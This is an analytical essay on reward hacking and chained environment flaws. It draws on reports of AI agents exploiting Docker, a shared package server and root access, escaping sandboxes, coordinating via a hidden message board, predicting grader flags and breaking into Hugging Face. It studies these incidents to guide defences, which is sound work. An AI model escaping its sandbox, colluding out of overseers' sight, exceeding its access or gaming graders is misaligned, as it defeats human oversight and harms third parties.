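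One of their smaller experiments comes close to planting a chain. They hid the Wordle solution at six levels of difficulty and ran each of five models 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and the key was in a separate folder, so the model needed both. Three models hacked less often as the difficulty increased. The other two always read the file when the prompt told them where it was and never did otherwise. The file system was equally crowded at the two hardest levels, so the encryption was the main change between them. But decrypting a file also takes more work than reading one, so any drop in hacking at the hardest level could come from either the extra work or the need for a second flaw.

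*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a later paper from the same group, used more realistic tasks. It added a folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests to 89 command-line tasks. When the prompt contained no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. Gemini still read the folder in 16.3% of runs when the prompt explicitly told it not to.

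Opening the files isn't always an attempt to deceive. A note in the folder described the contents but didn't forbid access, and in one unwarned run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The main limitation for studying chains is that Roth and colleagues always planted the solution and the tests together. All 30 of GPT-5.6 Sol's unwarned hacks involved reading the tests, and 22 also involved reading the solution, but the experiment can't show what the model would have done if only one had been available.

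### The case for better component review

Many reward hacks need only one flaw, so a sceptic could call chains a distraction. Three of the ten BenchJack exploits needed only one, as did most of the planted hacks. In one of Thaman's runs, the model o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log. It found a folder of grading data next to the log and copied the identifiers from there, which took two commands instead of about eight. When Thaman removed the folder, the same model solved the task as intended.

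One strict check would have broken even the chained exploits, which strengthens the sceptic's case. The checklist includes keeping reference answers off the model's file system, which would have stopped the WebArena exploit, and running the grader outside the model's container, which would have stopped Terminal-Bench's. It also includes restricting internet access to the sites a task needs, which would probably have stopped MLE-bench's. Someone reviewing a single component could have raised any of these points without knowing about the rest of the chain.

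The way researchers look for hacks may exaggerate how often a single flaw is enough in well-protected environments. BenchJack instructs its agent to keep the exploit simple and not to demonstrate several methods. If one flaw is enough to hack a benchmark, neither an auditor nor a model has any reason to look for a chain. Chains probably matter more after developers have removed the easy flaws, but the second audits don't clearly show this. On WebArena and OSWorld, the exploits that survived the first repairs each relied on one remaining flaw in the scoring.

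Strict rules also face practical objections, as the open network in MLE-bench shows. Reviewing every component is a lot of work when the flaws differ from task to task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 331 hackable command-line environments and 3,632 runs in which models exploited them. The exploits were specific to individual tasks rather than the shared harness, so a developer couldn't remove them all with one repair. This is more reason to review each task's grader carefully, but it also makes it likely that some reviews will miss a flaw.

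Present evidence supports the sceptic's view that stricter component review would prevent most of these hacks, including many that need two flaws. But developers may still grant exceptions, as in the worked example.

### Switching two flaws on and off

A controlled experiment could measure how much each flaw contributes to a reward hack. Researchers would take an environment with two suspected flaws, A and B, and build versions with both flaws, only A, only B, and neither. They would run the same model many times in each version and count the rollouts that earned reward without doing the task. Comparing the counts would show whether one flaw is enough for the hack or the model needs both.

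| Flaws present | If A and B form a chain | If either is enough | If A is enough and B only helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No hacks | No hacks | No hacks |
| Only A | No hacks | Hacks | Some hacks |
| Only B | No hacks | Hacks | No hacks |
| Both | Hacks | Hacks | More hacks |

The versions with one flaw would need enough rollouts to put a low upper bound on the hack rate. If 300 rollouts with only flaw A produced no hacks, the researchers could be 95% confident that that version's hack rate was below about 1%.

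The closest published experiment tests two flaws that can each be exploited alone. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave models machine learning tasks in which they could cheat by editing the evaluation script or by letting the training code read the test data. They ran versions with both flaws, each one alone, and neither. A scripted attack succeeded in every run with at least one flaw and never succeeded without one. Atinafu and Cohen call the flaws "independent failure modes", and their results match the table's middle pattern, in which either flaw is enough.

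When the two language models weren't following the script, however, they tampered with the evaluation in half of their runs but never touched the test data, so protecting the evaluation script was enough to stop them. A developer who tested only these models might have concluded that the test-data flaw was harmless. Similarly, a chain of flaws could look safe in an experiment if the model never tries to combine them.

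Thaman tested four defences separately and then all together, but not in pairs. The hacking rate was 6.5% with no defences, between 3.8% and 5.2% with any one of them, and 0.8% with all four. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but the combined reduction was only 5.7. Unless the difference is due to chance, some hacks must have been preventable by more than one defence. This would be expected if those hacks were chains, since removing any one flaw breaks a chain. It could also happen if two defences blocked the same flaw, for example by hiding a file and by forbidding access to it. Testing the defences in pairs wouldn't distinguish between these explanations unless each defence removed a different flaw.

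Zheng and colleagues applied something like the removal test to recorded hacks. For each of six standard isolation measures, they worked out which hacks it would have prevented on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of their seven categories. None of the six measures helped with graders that pass work after an error, or with tests that don't capture the purpose of the task. Because they analyzed past runs, they couldn't tell whether a model would have tried another route if one had been blocked.

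No published study seems to have run all four versions with two flaws that need each other. Testing finished models in them would be a reasonable start, but training a separate model in each version would be more informative, because a chain that a finished model never tries might still appear after thousands of training rollouts. Researchers could also give the sandbox, harness and grader to different reviewers and the whole environment to another group. If the separate reviewers approved both flaws but the other group found the hack, this would be direct evidence that reviewing components separately misses chains.

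## Three OpenAI tasks completed through unintended combinations of access

OpenAI has described three cases in which a model combined several kinds of access without being told to. One happened in a 2024 test of hacking skills, and the other two happened in training, where the models earned reward for what they did. OpenAI's accounts are a paragraph or two long, so readers have to infer some of the links between steps.

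### A container that failed to start

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024, covers tests of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text called the flag. In one challenge, the vulnerable program should have been running in a separate container that the model could reach over a network. A bug in OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure stopped the container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

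The model treated a network fault as a possible cause and scanned the network for the missing container. It found the management interface of Docker, the software that runs the containers, which a misconfiguration had made accessible. The model used it to list the containers, identify the broken one and look briefly for the cause of the failure. When it couldn't repair the container, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the flag, then read the flag in the new container's log.

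Blocking the management interface would have stopped this, but repairing the challenge container would not have, because the model could presumably have started a second copy of a working container in the same way. The broken container therefore fails the strict removal test, although it apparently led the model to scan the network.

A security reviewer who asked only whether a model could escape would have been right to call the exposed interface harmless. OpenAI explains that its security didn't rely on the barrier between the containers and their host, and that the infrastructure remained secure despite the misconfiguration. But the interface also gave access to the flag, which affects the test's validity, and whoever wrote the challenge had little reason to check the host's network settings.

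OpenAI called the behaviour "benign and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting tasks" that it expects of models, but also wrote that the case reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. Both descriptions fit, since an engineer with a broken server might take most of the same steps, and the model gained control of other containers because its assigned goal had become impossible.

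The type of test also makes the behaviour hard to judge. OpenAI chose its harder challenges partly because solving them took two or more linked exploits. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found to the professional-level challenges were shortcuts the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. Such contests reward finding unexpected routes, and nothing marks where the challenge ends and the evaluator's own infrastructure begins.

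In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not observed this reward hacking in the cybersecurity tests of the finished o1 model. Either a change in the model or repairs to the infrastructure could explain this.

### A hidden library with a testing function

*OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, mainly covers the July incident, in which models under test broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators also reviewed those models' training and found new ways the models had gamed their tasks.

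In one task, a model had to recreate a software library, a package of reusable code, without seeing the original. A testing function let the model send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. This setup was intentional, because the model was supposed to work out what the library did from its behaviour.

The model found a vulnerability that let it write files into the environment where the library was kept. This gave it direct access to the original code, which it copied exactly into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the vulnerability was in the testing interface and that nobody had known about it. The post also quotes the model's reasoning just before it acted, when it considered whether copying was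 allowed but went ahead without finding out: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

OpenAI doesn't explain how writing files led to reading the library. Probably something in that environment ran or loaded a file the model had written, and the testing function returned the result. If so, the hack depended on the vulnerability, source code stored where the tests ran, and a grader that accepted an exact copy. Fixing the vulnerability would have stopped it. Storing the source code elsewhere would also have stopped it, if the library could run in compiled form. A grader that rejected exact copies would have stopped only this version, because a model that has read the code can rewrite it until it no longer matches.

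This is a weaker example of harmless-looking flaws than the container case, because the vulnerability was a real defect that anyone attacking the testing function alone could have found. The other two properties looked harmless only because everyone could assume that the function worked. Whoever stored the library could assume it was hidden, and whoever wrote the grader could assume that an exact copy was practically impossible. Both were relying on an interface that someone else may have built.

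### A timestamp that the interface couldn't set

In another training task, a model had to publish a post on a social media site that ran locally. The instructions required the post's "updated" time to read noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no control for setting it. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission. Perhaps the designers meant the environment's clock to show that time, so that any post saved normally would pass.

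The model explored its environment widely and found that its browser ran with root privileges. It used them to change a system setting that determines who may act as root, gave itself root access, and then accessed a running process to change the time of the post. It received a positive reward.

Giving the browser an ordinary account would probably have stopped the model. Running the site on a separate machine might also have worked, since the model's root access wouldn't have extended to it. The grader presumably checked only the time shown on the post. One that also examined the model's actions could have withheld the reward.

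A reviewer might have accepted the browser's privileges as a convenience. Most Terminal-Bench tasks also ran as root by default, which contributed to BenchJack's exploit. The missing control was easier to find, because anyone who tried to complete the task through the model's own interface would have noticed it. The usual check with a reference solution might have missed it, because the solution could have passed by setting the time directly in the site's database, which the model was not supposed to be able to access.

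It's less clear that this was a reward hack, because the post ended up with the required time. A user might have been satisfied with the result, but probably not with the model taking over the machine to get it. OpenAI describes the behaviour as related to reward hacking and out of scope, but concedes that developers sometimes want models to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary difficult to draw during training.

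### The rise in probing

OpenAI found that models probed their infrastructure more often as training went on in one of the runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July incident. A chart in the technical report shows the rate over "some part of training", but OpenAI gives no starting or final rate in the text.

OpenAI's companion post describes the same trend as a rise in complex cheating, but most of what OpenAI counted was searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the provided tools. A model can do any of these without finding a flaw, let alone combining two. The chart therefore shows how often models looked for unintended access, but not how often they got it, used it in a chain or earned reward with it. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of cheating in training involved finding answers on public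 websites or in version histories, which usually takes only one leak.

OpenAI suggests that rewarding such behaviour made it more common, and the library and timestamp cases show that training did sometimes reward it. But the behaviour may also have become more common because rollouts grew longer during the run, giving models more time to explore, or because more of the later tasks were faulty. Measuring how often it occurred in tasks with working tools and in tasks with broken ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

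Another limitation is that the evidence for both training cases and for the rise in probing comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, did not cover earlier events in training.

### Missing tools and impossible tasks

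In the container and timestamp cases, the model started exploring after something it needed turned out to be missing. Supplying what was missing would have had a different effect from removing the excess access.

| Change | Could the model still use the shortcut? | Would it have much reason to? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the challenge container properly | Yes | No |
| Block the management interface | No | Yes |
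| Add a time control to the posting interface | Yes | No |
| Run the browser without root privileges | Probably not | Yes |

A missing tool gives the model less access than the task needs, so it isn't a flaw in the usual sense. It also isn't strictly a link in the chain, because the shortcut works even when the tool is present. In the four-version experiment described earlier, it would match the pattern in which one flaw is enough and the other only helps, though in training it can help a great deal.

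A missing tool looks harmless alone because a task that no rollout can complete has no effect on training. Excess access may also do little harm while the task can be solved honestly. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight solve a task honestly and another uses a shortcut. With GRPO, all five receive an advantage of about 0.77, so the update doesn't favour the shortcut over honest work. If a missing tool makes an honest solution impossible, the shortcut becomes the only success and its advantage rises to 2.65. Honest solutions may eventually become common enough to compete with the shortcut if the task is merely difficult, but they can't if it is impossible.

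OpenAI's observations fit this account. The company found that probing was particularly common in training when the expected tools or internet access were unavailable or broken. It had already noticed in 2024 that better reasoning led to more reward hacking on underspecified tasks and on tasks that bugs should have made impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July 2026 had usually received an impossible task by mistake. None of these findings comes from an experiment comparing the same task with and without the missing tool.

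Models don't always cheat when a task is impossible. *Reward Hacking*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% on deliberately impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, the rates were 13.3% and 3.8%.

The effect of a missing tool also depends on how persistent the model is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model, built to work for very long periods, often kept looking for a way around them. In one internal test, OpenAI told the newer model to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, which the sandbox blocked. Earlier models had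 given up on that part of the task, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted on GitHub.

Developers often create impossible tasks by accident. One of OpenAI's training tasks asked a model to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the sandbox had no internet access. Linking to the files and restricting the network were each reasonable choices, and only someone who considered both would have seen the problem. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

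OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight correctly report that a task is broken and get full reward, while one uses a shortcut. If the grader also gives the shortcut full reward, all the advantages are zero and training doesn't favour the shortcut. If the grader detects the shortcut and gives it no reward, its advantage is −2.65, so training discourages it.

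But the grader has to know which tasks are broken, and a developer who knew that could usually repair or discard them. Developers could break some tasks deliberately and hope that the model also learns to stop when a task is broken by accident. They would also have to penalise false reports, or a model could earn easy rewards by declaring hard tasks impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. But OpenAI had changed the pretraining data as well as the grading, so the comparison doesn't show how much the graders contributed.

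Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that developers will never eliminate impossible tasks, because even a sound task can break when circumstances change. He also thinks patching reward hacks one at a time is inadequate while the model is still inclined to look for them. His first point gives developers a practical reason to remove excess access even where it looks harmless, because they can do so without predicting which tasks will break.

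## The shared package server at OpenAI, April to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's models combined excess access on a much larger scale, using a server meant for installing software to leave each other messages, reach the internet and finally break into Hugging Face. Some steps exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, while others required only permissions that OpenAI had granted for ordinary reasons.

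### Software without the internet

Many tasks require software that isn't already in the sandbox. If sandboxes could download it directly from public sites, a model could use the same connection to look up answers or attack outside systems. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. A sandbox without internet access could request a package from the server, which fetched it from a public collection. This limited contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. Many sandboxes logged in to the server with the same credential, presumably because that was easier to manage than a separate one for each run.

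Other developers allow similar exceptions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark of hacking tasks that OpenAI was running when the incident happened. In the researchers' own setup, sandboxes could reach only an internal network and a short list of sites for installing software and build tools.

OpenAI and its outside investigators call each separate run of a model an agent. OpenAI meant to isolate most agents from one another, and each had its own container, but the containers shared the package server, Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate or to stop them from communicating.

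Someone reviewing the sandbox could have confirmed that it had no direct internet connection, and someone reviewing the server could have confirmed that packages arrived correctly. But the agents' isolation depended on both components, and the server didn't guarantee it.

### Messages between isolated runs

The first known stray file on the server dates from 20 April, but OpenAI gives no details of the task behind it. The first case it explains is from 8 May, in the spreadsheet task whose linked files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to make the server fetch them, a technique called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker can't send directly. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server.

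On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes and write their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board.

The agents didn't need a vulnerability to create the message board, because the credential OpenAI had given them let them write files as well as fetch packages. Write access would have been harmless if each run had its own storage, but the runs shared it. Separating the storage or making it read-only would have prevented the board, so write access and shared storage both pass the removal test. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) similarly concludes that even a leftover upload credential can give agents a shared memory.

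Another reasonable choice probably made the agents more likely to use the board. OpenAI trained its models to cooperate on some tasks through an official tool that let one model delegate work to others. It believes the models generalised from this and began to look for collaborators when the tool was switched off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

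By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access at around the same time, but the activity continued in June.

### The June alert and the July repairs

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a vulnerability in an old part of the server that renewed credentials. It let them turn the shared credential, which was intended for installing packages, into an administrator's. They then installed plugins to run their own commands on the server, and exchanged results and credentials on the board.

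The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a network scan. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The agents' heavy traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and the plugins. Over the next two days, OpenAI made several repairs:

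- It replaced the server with a new installation, which erased the old messages.
- It removed the shared credential from new workloads.
- It blocked the vulnerable parts of the server.
- It restricted the kinds of request that agents could make.

OpenAI also reported the vulnerability to JFrog. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication between agents was.

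### A new route within two days

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet. The rebuilt server had been online for less than 47 hours, and the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours earlier.

Later that day, agents created new message boards. On the main one, they made folders on the server and used the folder names as messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, this required only the permissions needed to install packages.

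The rebuilt server apparently accepted some requests without a credential. OpenAI's timeline includes anonymous requests on 8 and 9 July, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it could browse the server without logging in. ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, several vulnerabilities could be chained into a critical attack when anonymous access is enabled. This setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. If OpenAI had enabled it so that sandboxes could still install packages without the shared credential, the repair would have replaced one flaw in the chain with another. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether this happened.

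Erasing the messages also didn't change the model. The new board came largely from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the model more likely to use Artifactory as a message board again.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got around the controls by having Artifactory, an approved server, make requests for it.

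### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents combined exposed credentials with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

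The table shows what each stage used and what it supplied to later ones.

| Date | What happened | What it used | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent left a file on the server | Write access | A sign that agents could store things there |
| 12–13 May | Agents exchanged notes | The shared credential and shared storage | A way to pass on discoveries |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | A vulnerability and the server's own connection | A method that others could reuse |
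| 26 June | Agents became administrators | The shared credential and another vulnerability | Control of the server until the rebuild |
| 8 July | Agents found a new route and built new boards | The rebuilt server | Internet access and communication |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Internet access, exposed credentials and more vulnerabilities | Private data and further credentials |

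These stages don't strictly form a single chain. For example, the attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on the June takeover, since the rebuild removed the access gained in that takeover and the agents found another way out.

Some of the links were real software defects rather than harmless-looking choices. ToolsLib, citing the news site BleepingComputer, counts eight catalogued vulnerabilities in Artifactory that JFrog fixed in one release and credited to OpenAI's findings. A reviewer of OpenAI's configuration couldn't have been expected to know about these vulnerabilities, but could still have questioned the write access, the shared storage and the server's internet connection.

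### Repairing a link and removing a path

The July repairs didn't last because they fixed the known vulnerability in the server without raising the zero-day count, a network security term for the number of unknown vulnerabilities an attacker needs. That number was one, since a sandbox could reach the server and the server could reach the internet. Anyone with a diagram of the connections could have worked this out before the agents found anything.

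On 20 July, after another alert from its monitoring tool, OpenAI identified its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped ExploitGym, blocked the research sandboxes from using Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment.

| Change | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the vulnerable parts | The June takeover | Other vulnerabilities in the same server |
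| Removing the shared credential | The starting point for that takeover | Apparently, anonymous access |
| Erasing the server's contents | The old messages | The model's habit of looking for a board |
| Restricting requests | Some earlier methods | Folder names and a new route to the internet |
| Removing the server | Every route through it | Routes through other shared services |

The first four changes removed particular links, while the last removed the connection to the server, which every route through Artifactory needed. In attack-graph terms, that connection was a critical set on its own for those routes. Without it, an agent couldn't exploit any vulnerability in the server, including ones not yet discovered.

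JFrog emphasises the speed of repair, saying that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repair matters when many customers have the same vulnerability, but it doesn't help for long if the attacker can find the next one just as fast. The rebuild in early July was also quick, and it kept the agents off the internet for less than two days.

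Removing the server still left some workloads able to read web pages through a separate service called WebCache. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache, along with exposed credentials, to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. It greatly reduced the sandboxes' access to WebCache on 20 July. It now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific workflows.

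Removing a path has a drawback, because tasks still need software. One compromise would be a read-only server with approved packages and no internet connection. Agents couldn't leave messages on it or send requests through it. But some tasks would lack a package that nobody had thought to include, and missing resources had led agents to explore the shared server in May. Developers would have to check that agents could complete each task with the packages provided.

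### Chains assembled across separate runs

A model normally has to complete a whole chain within one rollout to benefit from it. The message board removed this limit because an agent could start from what others had already found.

Suppose a chain has three steps, and each run has a 1% chance of finding the next step. If every run starts from the beginning, about one run in a million completes the chain. If each run can start from everything earlier runs have posted, each step takes about 100 runs on average, and the whole chain takes about 300. The real agents were less efficient because they duplicated work and sometimes interfered with each other, but tens of thousands of them were running.

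The attack on Hugging Face developed in a similar way. One agent asked the board for Hugging Face credentials. Another found some, and the next day it discovered how to get private information from Hugging Face's servers. A third reproduced the method and posted it, and then hundreds of agents joined in. A fourth then ran commands on the servers.

Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent normally learns nothing about grading after it submits, because its run ends. On the board, agents arranged for automatic messages about the grading process to be sent after they had stopped. Even a longer single run could not have learned anything this way.

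Discoveries could also pass between different models. On 19 July, agents powered by a second internal model found signing keys and code that earlier attackers had left in a readable part of the server, and used them to gain administrator access. The second model didn't have to repeat the original attack, so a review of its run alone would have shown only the last part of the chain.

It's less certain that the board was a necessary link in the intrusion. The first agent to reach the internet after the rebuild did so about 16 hours before the first message on a new board. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials also discovered the first way to extract private data. It had apparently started the search because of a request on the board, but a persistent agent might have had the same idea alone. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved several things together that even a very long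 run probably couldn't have alone, but they say it's difficult to measure how much the coordination helped.

The board therefore made the attack much larger and probably faster, whether or not the attack needed it. The board also limits what developers can conclude from testing one agent at a time. An agent that can't complete a chain in a thousand separate trials might complete it quickly if the trials share a place to write. JFrog says the full sequence took three million GPU hours, far more computing than a routine security test would use.

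OpenAI concludes that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". The incident supports this, although giving sandboxes read-only access to the package server would have prevented the original message board.

### Predictable flags and a missing check

The agents found a second chain, in the way OpenAI graded ExploitGym. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks gives the model a program with a known vulnerability and usually an input that triggers it. The model has to turn the vulnerability into a working attack that reads a hidden flag.

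Wang, Schiller and colleagues designed a two-stage grader. It first checks whether the model submitted the right flag. A second model then reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack used the intended vulnerability. To test this judge, they compared two models with human experts on 58 runs. One model agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

Each task had a different flag, but the flags were predictable because a formula generated them from information about the task and a default seed. An agent suggested this within an hour of the first message on the main board, and another later confirmed it by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

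The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the second check to reject a calculated flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. If so, an agent could have passed any task by calculating and submitting the flag.

A secret random seed would have stopped this hack, and so would a judge that worked as designed. A reviewer of the flags could accept the lack of a secret seed by assuming that the judge would catch a flag obtained in the wrong way, and leaving out the judge could seem safe to someone who thought only a successful attack would reveal the flag.

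The missing judge was not harmless on its own, however. In tests with standard defences switched off, Wang, Schiller and colleagues counted how often models captured a flag and how often they used the intended vulnerability to do it.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended vulnerability | Through another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |

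The models often found a different vulnerability that was easier to exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues consider this an important sign of ability but don't count it as solving the task. Without the judge, GPT-5.5 would have scored 210 instead of 120. The missing check was therefore enough for a hack on tasks with an easier vulnerability. The two flaws formed a chain only on tasks where no attack was possible, because a model also needed the predictable flag there.

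Because the agents mistakenly expected a second check, many didn't trust the calculated flag and kept looking for ways to make it acceptable. The belief also led many to research ways to alter the records of their own runs, with limited success. Wijk and colleagues didn't carefully investigate what agents finally submitted, so it's unclear how many used the calculated flag anyway.

A description of strict grading can therefore discourage a simple hack while encouraging a model to attack the grader. This doesn't justify leaving the check out, but the agents would have had the same reason to try to get around it if OpenAI had implemented it. OpenAI could have addressed the problem more directly by giving the agents tasks they could solve, or a way to report that a task was impossible.

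### Tasks that nobody solved

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI never saw solved may still be possible. Wang, Schiller and colleagues don't have a known solution for every task, and acknowledge that some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable. Wijk and colleagues cite the benchmark developers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If that applied to the whole benchmark, it would be at least 269 tasks, which is more than 198. Models may have passed some of those tasks in unintended ways, or the estimate may be too high.

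Difficult tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to discover a message board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from the tasks being impossible and how much from the extra time.

### Two accounts of the motive

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its August technical report likewise says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

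Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents were mainly interested in how the grader worked, because many already believed their tasks had no solution. To test this, they had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
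| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts overlap, since most of these agents had both of the first two reasons. When each agent was assigned one main reason, it was interest in the grader for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. This distinction is uncertain, because an agent might have wanted to read other runs to learn how the grader had treated them.

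The evidence for the second account is limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, for much of the analysis, and they warn that it may have presented the agents' reasoning too charitably. The 100 agents had all joined within about an hour, so their reasons may not match those of the agents that started the attack.

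OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier training and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It could redact non-public information, although the investigators say no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI had access to the training runs and far more internal data, but it was investigating its own models and security. Its report gives no comparable count of the agents' reasons.

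If the agents were mainly looking for solutions, developers could make a repeat less likely by keeping solutions off any system that a model might reach. That wouldn't have been enough if the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face could then have been a target even if it had held no solutions, because the agents only had to conclude that it might hold something useful about the grading.

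According to both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score in an unintended way. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Ethical concerns occasionally led an agent to limit what it did, but rarely stopped it from taking part. In all the runs they examined, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

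### Testing the reward-hacking explanation

Neither investigation ran experiments to find out why the models were willing to go so far. One explanation is that training had rewarded them for similar behaviour, as it did in the hidden-library and timestamp cases. To test whether this was plausible, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in vulnerable environments.

Anthropic trained a model about the size of its Opus models with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 environments that the company normally used for training and knew to be hackable. The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit them. Anthropic then placed it in simulated cybersecurity tests, including one based on the Hugging Face incident.

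In that simulation, Hacker-Opus attacked its package manager, stole credentials and moved to other machines. It then used Hugging Face to look for the answers and tried to take control of the grader. In a second simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face with a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked Hugging Face anyway, after confirming that the site appeared to be real. The starting checkpoint, from before this training, never made an unauthorised attack.

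The result makes reward hacking a plausible cause of OpenAI's incident, though Anthropic calls its conclusion tentative. Hacker-Opus isn't OpenAI's model, and Anthropic chose environments that it knew were vulnerable. The comparison with the starting checkpoint also can't separate the effect of learning to hack from the effect of more reinforcement learning. A model given the same amount of training in repaired versions of the 80 environments would be a better comparison.

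Hacker-Opus's behaviour fits the account by Wijk and colleagues, because its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a way to earn reward by misbehaving, so a developer who ran only such tests could have missed the problem.

If the explanation is right, flaws in a training environment can make a chain more likely in another environment, even one with no connection to the first. A hack that needs only one flaw might be enough to teach a model to look for unintended routes. The model could then combine harmless-looking permissions in an environment whose reviewers had never seen the original flaw.

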